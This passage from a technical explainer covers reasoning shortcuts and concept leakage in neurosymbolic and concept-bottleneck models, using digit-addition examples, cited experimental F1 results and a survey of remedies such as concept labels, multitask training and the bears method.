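These errors are not leakage, because each value depends only on the true digit in its picture and so can't contain more information about the sum, or about the other digit, than the true digit does. With a = 3 it contains less, because 2 and 4 both become 3. Rounding the outputs would change nothing, since they are already whole numbers. The network's symbols have the wrong meanings, but the addition rule works equally well with those meanings.

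More pictures of the same four sums can't rule out the two wrong solutions. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training set does, because then 2a = 4 and a must be 2. Any other sum that contains a 2, 3 or 4 would also rule them out, because a cancels out only in 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Concept labels work too, since once the network has learned from them to recognise a 2, the sums determine the 3 and the 4.

Another option is to train the network on a second task with the same pictures. If it also has to multiply, 2 × 3 = 6 rules out a = 4, and 2 × 4 = 8 rules out a = 3. Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments included a similar combination of addition and multiplication, with three pairs of digits. Networks trained on the sums alone had an F1 score of almost zero for recognising the digits. With both tasks, the score was between 98% and 100% in all three neurosymbolic systems they tested.

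Finally, the designer could require different digits to have different values. This would exclude both wrong solutions, since 2 and 4 share a value when a = 3, and 1 and 3 share one when a = 4. Training a second network to reconstruct the pictures from the predicted values would not enforce this requirement if the network received both values together. With a = 3, the two training pairs become "3 and 2" and "3 and 3", so the network could still tell them apart and redraw them correctly. The network would have to reconstruct each digit separately to reveal the problem.

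### When complete data are enough

In the four-sum task, shortcuts arise because most combinations are missing. Ordinary addition with all combinations of digits has no shortcuts if the network classifies each picture separately, because adding a digit d to itself requires 2r(d) = 2d, so r(d) = d. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) also reports that separate processing removes the shortcuts when training covers all the sums, but not when it covers only some of them.

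Complete data are not enough to prevent shortcuts if a network doesn't process each digit separately. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 networks with each of the three systems until they fitted the sums almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of the networks learned a shortcut. None learned one when the researchers made the networks process each digit separately.

A network that takes both pictures as input could label "4 and 5" as "3 and 6" but still label "4 and 4" correctly. Its label for the first picture would then depend on the second picture and reveal something about the second digit, so the shortcut would also be inter-concept leakage.

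Some rules allow shortcuts that no amount of task data can rule out. Suppose the label is "yes" if exactly one of two switches is on. A network that mistakes every "on" for "off" and every "off" for "on" still gives the right answer for all four combinations. A single reliable concept label, giving the true state of one switch, can expose the mistake.

### How common shortcuts are, and what has followed

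Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight made only of even digits and eight only of odd ones. All the networks processed each digit separately. DeepProbLog applies the rule exactly. The semantic loss penalizes violations of the rule during training, while a separate neural layer predicts the sum. Logic tensor networks allow statements to be partly true. The table gives F1 scores.

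| System | Sums | Digits | Digits, with concept labels | Digits, with labels and entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 88.0% |
| Semantic loss | 99.3% | 0.2% | 21.5% | 41.5% |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 98.6% |

Guessing among ten digits would give an F1 of about 10%, so a score near zero means that the networks consistently mislabeled the digits, as in the four-sum example. Concept labels helped little on their own, but they worked much better with an entropy term, which encourages the network to use all ten digits about equally often. The semantic loss benefited least, and the researchers suspect that this is because its extra neural layer gives the network more freedom.

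They also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The F1 was 71.4% for the actions but only 39.4% for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept F1 to 60.5% and lowered the action F1 to 68.2%. Some of these labels were poor. In many scenes that allowed a left turn, for example, annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent. The drop in action F1 therefore doesn't measure only how much the shortcuts contributed.

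Since concept labels are expensive, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues proposed in 2024 to identify the unreliable concepts instead of correcting them. Their method, bears, trains several networks to predict the task labels correctly while making their concept predictions differ as much as possible. On the four sums, an ideal group of networks would all predict the same digit for a picture of a 0 or a 1, but for a picture of a 2 their predictions would be split evenly between 2, 3 and 4. A user would see one-third confidence in each digit and know not to trust that concept. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses the same four sums as a benchmark for ambiguous concepts.

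More recently, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on the task with even and odd digits. Its theoretical argument assumes that examples of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. This assumption is easier to satisfy with handwritten digits than with street scenes, although the researchers also report improvements on the driving data.

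Another approach is to look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the possible meanings of the symbols as unknowns and the training examples as constraints on them, as in the calculation with a. One simple check is whether two concepts can swap meanings without breaking a constraint. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for ruling out shortcuts. For example, if two digits may share a value, no swap works for the four sums, but two wrong solutions remain.

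*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes learning concepts with the wrong meanings from a cruder failure, satisfying a rule trivially. A network that never detects a red light never breaks the rule "if there is a red light, stop". If the action comes from a separate output, as with the semantic loss, the network can drive correctly and obey the rule without learning the concept.

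### What each design leaves to training

| Design | What the designer fixes | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | The concept that each score must predict | What else the score contains |
| Auxiliary loss | That the network also predicts the concepts | Whether the label depends on them |
| Module network | The order of the modules | Which work each module does |
| Fixed rules | How the label follows from the concepts | What each concept means |

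A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Hard concepts remove most leakage but don't correct the wrong digits. Concept labels can correct the digits, but ordinary CBMs are trained with such labels and still leak, because this training makes a score contain its concept but doesn't keep other information out. Restricting what a module receives helped in the module networks, and processing each digit separately helped with complete addition, but neither helps when a rule works equally well with two sets of meanings.

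A CBM trained with few concept labels can both leak information and learn concepts with the wrong meanings. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to models that learn the step from concepts to label instead of receiving it as a rule. Shortcuts are easier to learn in such models. Suppose a network gives every digit d the value 9 − d. A fixed addition rule would then give wrong sums, but a learned label predictor can add the two values and subtract the result from 18, which gives the correct sum for all 100 pairs even though every digit is wrong. Training on every pair therefore rules out this error only if the rule is fixed. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to recover both the right concepts and the right rule, even when the researchers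 combined several remedies.
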